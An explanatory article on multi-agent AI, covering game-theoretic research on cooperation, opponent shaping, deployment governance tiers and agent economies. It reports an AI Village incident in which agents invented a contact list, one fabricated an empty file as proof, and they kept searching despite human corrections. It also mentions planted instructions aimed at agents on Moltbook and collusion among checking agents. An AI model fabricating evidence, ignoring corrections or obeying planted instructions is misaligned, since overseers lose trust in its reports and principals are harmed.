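# Multi-agent AI as a deployment setting and as a research problem in cooperative AI

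## What "multi-agent AI" means in deployment and in research

Multi-agent AI is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with several AI agents at once, rather than one system and its user. The term has two main meanings. It can refer to a deployment setting in which many AI agents, often working for different people, act in the same environment and affect one another. It can also refer to a kind of research problem, in which a researcher specifies some agents, their interests and a measure of success, and then asks how to design the agents, or the rules they act under, so that they cooperate.

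"Multi-agent AI" can mean a deployment setting or a research problem. The two often overlap in practice, but neither implies the other. A company may not think of its shopping assistant as part of a multi-agent system, but it is operating in a multi-agent setting if it releases the assistant into a market full of other firms' assistants. Training two simulated farmers to share a river is research on a multi-agent problem, whether or not the farmers are ever deployed.

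### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers create most models by *training* them, which means using data to adjust the model's numerical parameters until its outputs score well against examples or feedback. *Deployment* is the use of a model after training, although developers also retrain models they have already deployed. Developers choose what a model encounters in training but have much less control over what it encounters in deployment.

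*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, without the need for examples of the right action. The system tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. When several agents learn together, one agent's reward may depend on what the others do, and their behaviour is changing too.

An *AI agent* is a model together with the software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and continue. This is close to the definition that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. For example, a coding agent reads an error message, edits a file, runs the program again and checks the result. Their definition requires this loop, so it excludes models that only answer a prompt. It includes chess engines and self-driving cars, although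 most current discussion concerns agents built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that an agent works "with little to no human oversight". Words like "plan" here describe outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them, and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

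An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A group of agents may serve one principal, as when a firm runs ten agents on one project, or several principals with different interests. *Alignment* means making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that current practice tends to emphasise behaviour.

Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could raise its own payoff by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each gets 1 if both keep to their own left or both to their own right, and 0 otherwise. Then "both left" and "both right" are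 both equilibria. Now suppose each driver gets 2 if both keep left. "Both right" is still an equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would cause a crash and get 0. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for every agent than another available outcome.

### Several agents in training, several agents in use

Training several agents together is one of the main ways a multi-agent research problem affects a finished system. So a rough way to see that the two meanings differ is to ask whether an AI system's training involved several agents and whether its use does.

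| | **One AI agent or model in use** | **Several AI agents in use** |
|---|---|---|
| **Training did not involve several agents** | An ordinary chatbot answering one person | Separately trained assistants trading in one market |
| **Training involved several agents** | A Go program that learned by playing against itself | Models trained to work in large teams of subagents |

The chatbot needs little comment: one model, one user, and training aimed at that arrangement.

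A Go program can learn by self-play, playing both sides of every training game, so that its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) is the best-known example. The finished program plays a person or analyses a position with no other AI agent present, so releasing it does not create a population of interacting agents. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, still count Go among the most renowned achievements of multi-agent research. That research did not involve cooperation, because one player's win in Go is the other's loss.

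In a market, by contrast, different companies train assistants to serve their own users, and the assistants then meet as buyers and sellers. Microsoft researchers studying such trade in a simulated economy, *Magentic Marketplace*, treat an open market as one of several possible futures, alongside closed platforms and markets in which only one side uses agents. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a small real market, a week of classified ads for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both parties to each sale. It is an imperfect example because all the agents were versions of Anthropic's own model, Claude, and related models may work together better or worse than unrelated ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty that agents serving different principals "may not have been trained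 together" and must apply what they learned with other partners. Reid and colleagues list "single-user training" as a risk factor for the same reason. A language model that learned to serve one person in one conversation does not reliably keep separate what it knows about several parties.

For the last cell, the clearest public case is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Given a large task, the model acts as an orchestrator that splits the work, creates subagents to do the parts at the same time, and assembles their results. Kimi's announcement says it can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls for one task. The developers used reinforcement learning to teach the orchestrator when and how to split the work. It might otherwise learn to do everything alone, so they added a reward for creating subagents. Because that reward could encourage it to create useless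 ones, they added another for subtasks that the subagents complete. Both extra rewards shrink to zero during training, so that eventually only the quality of the final result is rewarded. On tasks that required a wide search for information, the orchestrator and its subagents scored 79.0% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 72.8% for a single agent.

Even this case fits the table imperfectly, because Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each subagent did its part, and the developers wanted to avoid guessing which of them deserved the reward. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) describes a bolder arrangement, in which a root agent and its clones share the same parameters and learn together under a single reward for the whole task, so the model learns both how to hand out work and what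 to send back.

For many products, an outsider can tell which column they belong in but not which row. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the public material on two widely used coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it trained the agents specifically to coordinate.

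The table also omits some work that belongs to the second meaning. Some multi-agent research problems can be addressed without training, for example by changing who may communicate or who bears a loss while leaving the agents as they are.

In a third use of the word, several agents are a technique for building or checking one system. The standard example is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors and the judge will reach a better answer than he or she could alone. Hammond and colleagues point out that a growing number of safety proposals are "implicitly multi-agent" in this way. Because debate aims at one trustworthy system, it can be set aside here, except where agents meant to check one another might collude, that is, cooperate in ways their overseers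 do not want.

### A short history

Research on interacting artificial agents is much older than the present wave of products. It grew out of a community that called its subject distributed AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, on Dafoe and colleagues' account, researchers mainly simulated interacting populations; in the 1990s and early 2000s they turned to building systems for problems that are spread out by nature, such as auctions, disaster response and negotiation. The field acquired its own journal, conference and programming platforms, several of which *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) lists in a warning to newer researchers against "reinventing the wheel". Meanwhile machine learning took up games. Its famous successes, in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, came mostly in two-player games of pure conflict, and there was a good technical reason for this. In such games a strategy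 that secures the best guaranteed result is also part of an equilibrium, so a designer can aim for it without knowing who the opponent will be. The habit went deep. When Dafoe and colleagues examined citations, they found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. (They sorted papers by keyword, so the figures are rough.)

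The same 2020 paper proposed cooperative AI as a separate field of AI research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Agents built on language models then brought the subject into practical use. Early in 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents in use as relatively rare. By August 2026 Reid and colleagues, who had consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found commercial agents in most industry sectors, though few organisations were deliberately connecting them. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Later that year OpenAI was offering developers a beta feature called "Multi-agent", in which one model starts and coordinates others. By default it runs up to three subagents at a time, with no fixed limit on the total. Most present cases are still teams that serve a single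 principal, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, but groups of agents from different principals are beginning to appear.

### Where different authors draw the line

The two meanings overlap in more than the bottom right cell of the table. People worried about deployed agents propose research to address their concerns, and researchers usually hope their solutions will be deployed. A team such as Kimi's is both a product and an object of study. This overlap helps explain why there is no agreed boundary between the two meanings and why writers use "multi-agent system" for quite different things.

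Reid and colleagues use one of the broadest definitions, which requires only that more than one agent operates and that the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this through messages or through something they share, such as a file that both can edit. Two office assistants that keep moving the same meeting in a shared calendar therefore qualify, even if neither owner knows about the other's software. Reid and colleagues then sort such systems by how much governance the agents share, from a single organisation to the open internet. Hammond and colleagues instead emphasise systems that interact and adapt in response to one another.

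Other authors have a designed team in mind. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as "a computerized system composed of multiple interacting intelligent agents" and attributes its efficiency to the division of labour, in which a large task is split into many small ones and another agent can take over if one fails. This explanation fits rival firms' shopping agents badly, since nobody divided the labour between them or could reassign it. *SwarmBench* (2026) uses the narrower term "agent swarm", which requires one orchestrator, subagents created during the task, and parallel work. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) treat technology as the important division. Members of classical systems exchange low-level information about their states, while in newer systems large models reason together about meaning.

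Cooperative AI extends beyond all of these definitions because Dafoe and colleagues include tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as language translation, which may involve no AI agent. They avoided the older label because a name like "multi-agent AI", they wrote, does not indicate what the research is for.

These differences in meaning can change whether a factual claim is true. The claim that multi-agent systems are still rare in business was roughly true in mid-2026 for agents that an organisation had deliberately connected across departments. It was much more doubtful for agents that affect one another at all, because Reid and colleagues also report that assistants working for different people in the same organisation may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

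## How a multi-agent research problem is set up

Before training agents to cooperate, a researcher has to specify who the agents are, what they can do and what counts as doing well. The usual format is the *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game. "Game" is used in the mathematical sense, which covers traffic and trade as well as chess. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) found that most of the research they reviewed on learning among several agents used this format, and much of the newest work still does.

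### The parts of a stochastic game

A stochastic game is written G = ⟨N, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. The table describes each part and gives its value in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game worked through below.

| Part | Meaning | In the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| N | The players, numbered 1 to n | Two agents |
| S | The states, or situations the players can be in | The start of play, and the four possible results of the previous round |
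| A | The actions open to each player | Cooperate or defect |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | The moves just made become the new state, with certainty |
| R | Each player's payoff, given the state and everyone's actions | 5, 3, 1 or 0 |
| Ω, O | The possible observations, and how states give rise to them | Both agents see the previous round |
| γ | The discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later payoffs count | Often close to 1, such as 0.96 |

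Play goes round in a loop. Each player receives an observation of the current state. Its *policy*, the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action, then produces an action. All the players act at once, and their actions together determine the payoffs and the chances of each next state. A player's overall result is its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less:

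V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the agent's payoff in the first round, r₁ its payoff in the second, and so on, and E means the average over chance. The same definition gives the standard setting for ordinary reinforcement learning when there is only one player, and a repeated game when there is only one state. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, but researchers treat the previous round's moves as a state so that the agents can react to them.

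The researcher also chooses a *learning rule*, which determines how the agents change with experience and is not part of the game itself. The researcher then chooses a criterion of success, such as the agents' combined payoff, one agent's own payoff, or how well an agent holds up against a partner that tries to exploit it. Shoham and colleagues also ask what the agents know, which is easy to leave vague. The agents might know the whole payoff table or only their own rewards, and they might or might not see what the others did.

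### A worked example

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to keep a bargain that helps both (cooperate) or break it (defect). In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

| | **Agent 2 cooperates** | **Agent 2 defects** |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agent 1 gets more by defecting whatever agent 2 does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if agent 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if agent 2 defects. The same is true for agent 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. The game is *mixed-motive* because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

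Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. In the experiments of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the prompt gives two language models these payoffs and a 70% chance, after each round, that the game continues. Suppose that agent 2 plays *tit-for-tat*, which means it cooperates first and then copies agent 1's previous move. If agent 1 always cooperates, it can expect 3 points a round for an average of 3⅓ rounds, or 10 points. If it always defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of about 7.3. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gives 9.9. So two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, but they would not be if the chance of another round fell below two-thirds. (The real experiment is more complicated, since its players can exchange messages and sometimes make unintended moves.) Two agents that always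 defect are also in equilibrium, and the rules of the game don't determine which of these outcomes a pair of learning agents will reach.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

The simplest learning rule for several agents is to let each one learn as if it were alone. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' parameters. A *naive learner* changes its parameters by a small step in whatever direction most increases its own expected payoff, on the assumption that the other agent stays as it is:

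θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

V₁ is agent 1's expected payoff, ∇₁V₁ is its gradient (how fast V₁ changes with each of agent 1's parameters), and δ is the step size.

Suppose first that the agents have no memory. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q. From the payoff table, agent 1's average payoff per round is

V₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The slope of agent 1's payoff with respect to p is −1 − q, which is negative for every value of q, so agent 1 always learns to cooperate less. By symmetry, so does agent 2. If both start at 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, each drops to 0.35. If only agent 1 had updated, its payoff would have risen from 2.25 to about 2.48. Because both updated, each agent's payoff fell to about 1.93. Agent 2's cooperation is worth at least 3 points a round to agent 1, but agent 1's update has no term for its possible influence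 on that cooperation.

Agents with memory can play tit-for-tat, but it can still be hard for them to learn. An untrained partner is often roughly as likely to cooperate whatever happened last round, so cooperating with it brings little or no later benefit. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave pairs of naive learners a memory of the previous round and trained them 50 times. The payoffs differed slightly from those above, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98.

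Language models start out differently because they have already learned a lot about how people behave. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten rounds with the payoffs in the table above and no training on the game. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size was. Small details of the set-up also mattered. The models knew that the tenth round was the last, and Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, although it had cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds.

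However, models that start out cooperating stop doing so under naive training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning, each agent pursuing its own reward. They removed the game's name and called the moves A and B so that the models could not simply recall what they had read about the game. All the models' payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and drifted down to it.

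### Opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a learning rule that anticipates the other agent's next learning step. The general approach is now known as *opponent shaping*, where "opponent" means the other agent, even if it is a potential partner.

Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner and is about to change its parameters by Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is agent 2's step size. Instead of improving V₁(θ₁, θ₂), agent 1 improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after agent 2 has learned. For a small step this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Since Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, agent 1 can work out how its own behaviour will change what agent 2 learns. The resulting update is

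θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first two terms make up the naive rule. The last term multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2 by how much agent 1 can alter the direction of agent 2's learning.

In the version without memory, this extra term makes agent 1 learn to defect even faster, because agent 2 gains more by defecting the more agent 1 cooperates. Shaping helps only if agent 1 can respond to what agent 2 does. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x after agent 2 has cooperated and y after agent 2 has defected, while agent 2 still cooperates with a fixed probability q. Start with all three at 0.5 and take the average payoff over a long game. Naive learning lowers x and y equally, with a slope of −0.75 for each. The shaping term adds 10.5η to the slope for x and subtracts 14η from the slope for y. If η is 0.1, the totals are +0.30 and −2.15. Agent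 1 now learns to reward cooperation and punish defection, which is a step towards tit-for-tat. Once agent 1 reaches tit-for-tat, naive learning will move agent 2 towards cooperating.

In experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and their behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

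LOLA is hard to use in practice because an agent needs the other agent's payoffs, its parameters or an estimate of them, and an assumption about how it learns. *COLA* (2022) notes that the assumption of a naive partner is wrong whenever the partner is shaping too, and describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent tries to steer the other without allowing for being steered. LOLA is also hard to apply to language models because, according to Piche and colleagues, its computing requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters. Later methods avoid explicitly modelling the other agent. The best known is Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022), which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as a follow-up by the researchers behind LOLA.

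Work with language models began in 2025. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, against each other. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, so it could learn how its play changed the learner. Two ordinary learners ended at 1.00 each, the payoff for mutual defection. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper got 3.96, close to the maximum in their version of the game, and the learner got 0.10. The researchers then changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff, and the same method led both agents to cooperate.

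Piche and colleagues wanted agents to cooperate in a way that a selfish partner could not exploit. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the ordinary training update. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the term reinforces actions that also benefit the other agent, and if it has done worse, the term discourages those actions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 2.96 per round playing the prisoner's dilemma with itself, compared with 1.0 without the added term. In a harder bargaining game, new agents trained to exploit it learned to cooperate instead. Two of eight training runs were unstable and ended in greedy play, so the method is less reliable than those averages suggest. It also needs the other agents' reward information during training, though not afterwards.

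Two other 2026 papers, both using small networks trained from scratch, need less special machinery. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning by giving each agent a mixture of partners whose behavior it had to work out during play. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to find the update rule itself. Once trained, the rule needs only the agent's own payoffs and what it sees in play. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner facing an agent with this rule cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other almost all the time. This mutual cooperation is weaker evidence for cooperation out of self-interest than it looks, because when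 copies met in training, the researchers scored both on the pair's average payoff.

### Five research agendas, and a reply

Whether a result like 3.96 against 0.10 is a success depends on what the researcher was trying to do. Shoham and colleagues complained that work on multi-agent learning often left this unstated, and they separated five agendas:

- *Computational*: use learning as a way to calculate some property of a game, such as an equilibrium.
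- *Descriptive*: find out how people, animals or organisations actually learn around one another.
- *Normative*: find out which learning rules are in equilibrium, so that nobody would gain by switching to another rule.
- *Prescriptive, cooperative*: design learning for a team whose members share one payoff, and judge it by what the team achieves.
- *Prescriptive, non-cooperative*: design an agent that earns a high reward for itself among a given class of other agents.

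The exploitative shaper did very well by the last of these standards. Foerster and colleagues' claim that two LOLA agents may have no reason to change their learning rule belongs to the normative agenda. Most people would take cooperation to mean getting good joint results from agents with *different* payoffs. That goal does not fit neatly under any of the five agendas, though Shoham and colleagues said there might be others.

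They also argued that familiar criteria can rule out cooperation without anyone intending it. One popular criterion, *no regret*, requires that over time an agent do at least as well as it would have done by repeating any single action against the same moves by the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the other side's moves held fixed, defecting always scores 1 or 2 points more. An agent with no regret therefore has to defect, even against a tit-for-tat player who would have rewarded cooperation. Shoham and colleagues concluded that with several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching", but the no-regret criterion leaves out how one agent's behaviour teaches the other.

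The main reply came from the computer scientist Peter Stone in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007). Stone welcomed the attempt to clarify the field's goals but thought game theory was too narrow a frame for it. His example was robot soccer, in which each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. Writing this down as a game is possible in principle but does little to help researchers build a good team. They have to decide which parts of the problem an agent should learn, such as when and where to pass. Stone also pointed to radio spectrum auctions, often cited as a triumph of game theory, in which bidders found ways to exploit the designers' simplifications.

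Stone accepts that soccer is formally a game, so the disagreement is about how useful that description is. The language-model experiments offer some support to both sides. Writing the problem as a game made it possible to say exactly how far naive training had gone wrong. But Garcia Segura and colleagues had to limit each move to a single word-fragment from a fixed set, and they acknowledge that agents able to negotiate in ordinary language might shape each other quite differently.

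### The cooperative AI version

Dafoe and colleagues supplied the goal that the five agendas lacked. They start from a situation in which the agents could improve their joint welfare and describe that situation along several dimensions.

Multi-agent research problems differ in the agents' degree of common interest, from games in which the players' payoffs always rise together, through mixed motives, to pure conflict. They also differ in the kinds of agent involved, which may be humans, machines or organisations. A solution that works with one kind may not work with another. For example, self-driving cars that worked well with other autonomous vehicles have had trouble with assertive human drivers who inch forward at junctions.

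They also distinguish the *individual perspective*, where the goal is to make one agent better at cooperating, from the *planner perspective*, where the goal is to improve results for a whole population by changing its rules or institutions. LOLA applies the individual perspective to the prisoner's dilemma. A planner could instead leave both learners unchanged and fine each defection by more than 2 points. Each agent would then earn more points by cooperating, whatever the other did, and naive learners would learn to cooperate.

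Dafoe and colleagues sort the abilities that cooperation requires into four groups, which they illustrate with traffic. *Understanding* means grasping others' beliefs, aims and abilities, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. *Communication* includes warning the vehicles behind about debris on the road. *Commitment* is the ability to make promises others can rely on. A driver might let another car cut across the lane if the driver were sure it would keep moving, but not if it might stay there. *Institutions* are the shared rules and structures that support cooperation, from informal norms to congestion charges.

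They object to the name "multi-agent AI" because it doesn't name a goal. Fields such as AI safety and fairness are named after something researchers hope to achieve, whereas "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" name only a subject or a method. A program designed to take all of its opponent's money at poker fits all three. But the name "cooperative AI" can make the skills involved sound more benign than they are. Their paper acknowledges that cooperative abilities can be hard to separate from coercive ones. One example is the shaper that could exploit a learner or lead it to cooperate, depending on its payoffs.

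They steered the field away from *zero-sum games*, which are games of pure conflict such as Go, because agents in them have nothing to cooperate about. Problems of trust and commitment arise only when interests are mixed. They also argued that pure conflict is unusual. If each player in a two-player, two-action game ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 different games, and the great majority contain some common interest. That count doesn't measure how often each kind of game comes up in life, but they believe pure conflict is rare there too. They don't dismiss the older work on zero-sum games, since a technique developed for poker later proved useful in mixed-motive games.

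### What the set-up takes as given

Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' basic preferences as given and leave it to alignment researchers to ask whether an AI system's preferences match its user's intentions. Setting up the problem as a game requires further assumptions.

The setup assumes that the researcher knows who is taking part, though the agents may not. The agents trained by Weis and colleagues had to infer from play whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, but the researchers had built every partner in the pool and knew the proportion of each kind.

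Researchers also specify the payoffs as numbers. To make a shaper favour cooperation, Garcia Segura and colleagues edited one entry in its payoff table. In the bargaining game designed by Piche and colleagues, each agent has private information about how much it values the goods, but the researchers know both agents' values and can calculate the best possible joint result.

Finally, the researcher can reset the game and replay it. Lee and colleagues ran each pairing of agents in their matrix games for 128 separate lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds each. To find out why the naive learner had become so cooperative, they replayed each lifetime with their own agent fixed at its final policy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how the other agent's policy changed over time, not on the final policy alone.

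## How groups of AI agents form in deployment

In deployment, groups of agents mostly form through separate decisions by people who are not thinking about a group, whereas a researcher who sets up a game chooses the players in advance. Suppose a shop puts a customer-service agent on its website and expects people to use it. A customer who wants a refund sends an AI browser, which is also an agent, to argue the case. The shop now has two agents with opposed interests on its website. Reid and colleagues warn that companies can easily misclassify such systems, because the second agent belongs to someone else.

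People often acquire agents with little deliberation. Suppliers are building them into ordinary office software, so staff with no technical background get them by default. At home, anyone can run an agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source program released in January 2026, without approval from a risk or compliance department.

Many of these agents run on a few commercial models, so they have something in common even if they never communicate. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agents from different companies can therefore make the same mistake. They can also produce bad results by all making the same sensible choice. Reid and colleagues imagine a market such as insurance, in which one seller cuts its price slightly and a large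 number of shopping agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller.

Common infrastructure connects the agents more directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent is a standard for exchanging messages between agents. Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases. Major retailers run software that changes their prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. These products serve different purposes, but together they let an agent acting for one person affect agents that person has never heard of.

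### How deployment differs from a specified game

The games described earlier have a fixed list of players, but nobody has such a list for a deployed group of agents. A company may not know whether the other party to a chat is a person or an agent, or whose agent it is. It also cannot reliably count the parties, because one agent can pose as many by registering under different identities, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*.

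Nobody writes down the payoffs. Principals give instructions in ordinary language, and what an agent does may differ from what its principal meant. Reid and colleagues call this the *specification-execution gap*. Principals may also care about things they never thought to mention, so there is no agreed number for judging the result.

A group's membership changes as agents start and finish, and as newer models replace older ones. The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and pursue common goals, began with four agents running for two hours a day. It has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to Christine Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. If an orchestrator stops and its subagents get no signal to stop, they may keep running with nobody in charge of them.

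An operator can start any number of agents from one specification, which has no close parallel among people. Each agent acts separately because it has its own context, but all of them share any flaw in the specification. Copying also makes tit-for-tat less effective, because a player can punish a defector only if it recognises the defector next time, and an agent that can return under a new identity loses little from a bad reputation.

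Finally, a deployed group can't be reset to an earlier state. If one company's agent orders goods from another company, the seller may ship them within the hour, and the buyer can then only complain or dispute the contract at human speed. The set of possible actions can also change, because an agent can install a new tool or follow a link to a service its owner never approved.

### Three tiers of governance

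Reid and colleagues organise their report around the rules that two interacting agents share. They distinguish three tiers, and the failures in each tier carry over into the tiers below it in the table.

| Tier | Who can act | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular governance**: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation, over the whole system | Misread handoffs, errors that spread between agents, false agreement, leaks of one person's data to another |
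| **Federated governance**: several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation over its own agents; the parties to the agreement, or the platform's operator, over the rules and shared infrastructure | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, deals that one side cannot undo |
| **Open environments**: no common authority | Each organisation over its own agents; anything further depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure | Fake identities, tampered public tools, manipulation of the registries and reputation systems that agents rely on |

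Their example of singular governance is the AI Village, where one operator runs all the agents even though different companies made the models. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Asked by o3 to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared folder. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The operator had the power to end the search, and a person eventually stepped in. After months of similar inventions by o3, the operator removed it from the Village.

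Kozobarich's observations of the Village help explain why such errors last. An agent carries its memory from one session to the next as a summary, which tends to preserve conclusions and drop the doubts that went with them. In one incident she describes, agents spent a day searching for a document they had made up, then interpreted a human's correction as gaslighting.

Reid and colleagues use Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as their example of federated governance. Owners bring their own agents, and the platform sets the terms on which they interact. One risk assessment counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow, including 60 duplicate posts from a single account. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked. A separate disclosure found that people could edit existing posts without proving who they were. Even if an organisation vetted a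 post before its agent read it, someone could have altered the post in between, and only the platform's operator could prevent that.

The Village is also an example of agents working in an open environment. When its agents had to deal with outside agents, they built a public contact page on the code-sharing site GitHub and added themselves to directories that other agents use. The Village's operator governs its own agents but not those directories. Agents are also writing more of the tools that other agents find online. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Agents could in theory manipulate this infrastructure to their advantage, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed this at scale.

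The Village belongs in two tiers, so a tier is best understood as describing a connection between agents rather than a whole product. This complicates Reid and colleagues' statement that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there. The shop in the opening example left singular governance when a customer's agent arrived, without having chosen to.

### Planned and unplanned agent economies

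*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies groups of agents differently. It describes *sandbox economies*, sets of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and distinguishes them by how they began and how separate they are from the human economy.

An economy of AI agents may be *intentional*, if someone builds it for a purpose, or *emergent*, if it results from many people adopting agents. Its boundary may be *permeable*, so that events on one side affect the other, or *impermeable*. A simulated market for testing agents is intentional and close to impermeable. An emergent, fully permeable economy is the existing economy with AI agents taking part in it. An emergent economy could also be partly sealed, for instance if agents have trouble doing business with people.

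Permeability matters because it lets failures spread. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that a similar failure among AI agents could reach the wider economy. They propose, among other measures, giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. They don't recommend sealing the agents off completely, since an economy that could not affect the outside world would be useless.

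No single actor controls how permeable the boundary between the agent economy and the human economy is. A bank can refuse payments from agents, but if its rivals accept them, the agents remain connected to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and permeable economy unless people coordinate to prevent one, though they assume this and do not try to prove it. Reid and colleagues' interviews with companies offer some support for the expectation that the economy will be emergent. Few of the companies were connecting agents by design, but agents working for different people could still meet through shared files.

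These categories don't correspond exactly to the tiers. For example, office assistants that interfere with one another through a shared calendar are an emergent group, but one employer may govern them all.

### Project Deal

Anthropic deliberately set up a group of AI agents to trade employees' real belongings in an office market. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their answers became instructions for their agents, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, bargained in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting anyone.

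Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants learned which run counted only after completing a survey about all four. The run that counted used only Opus agents, which made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

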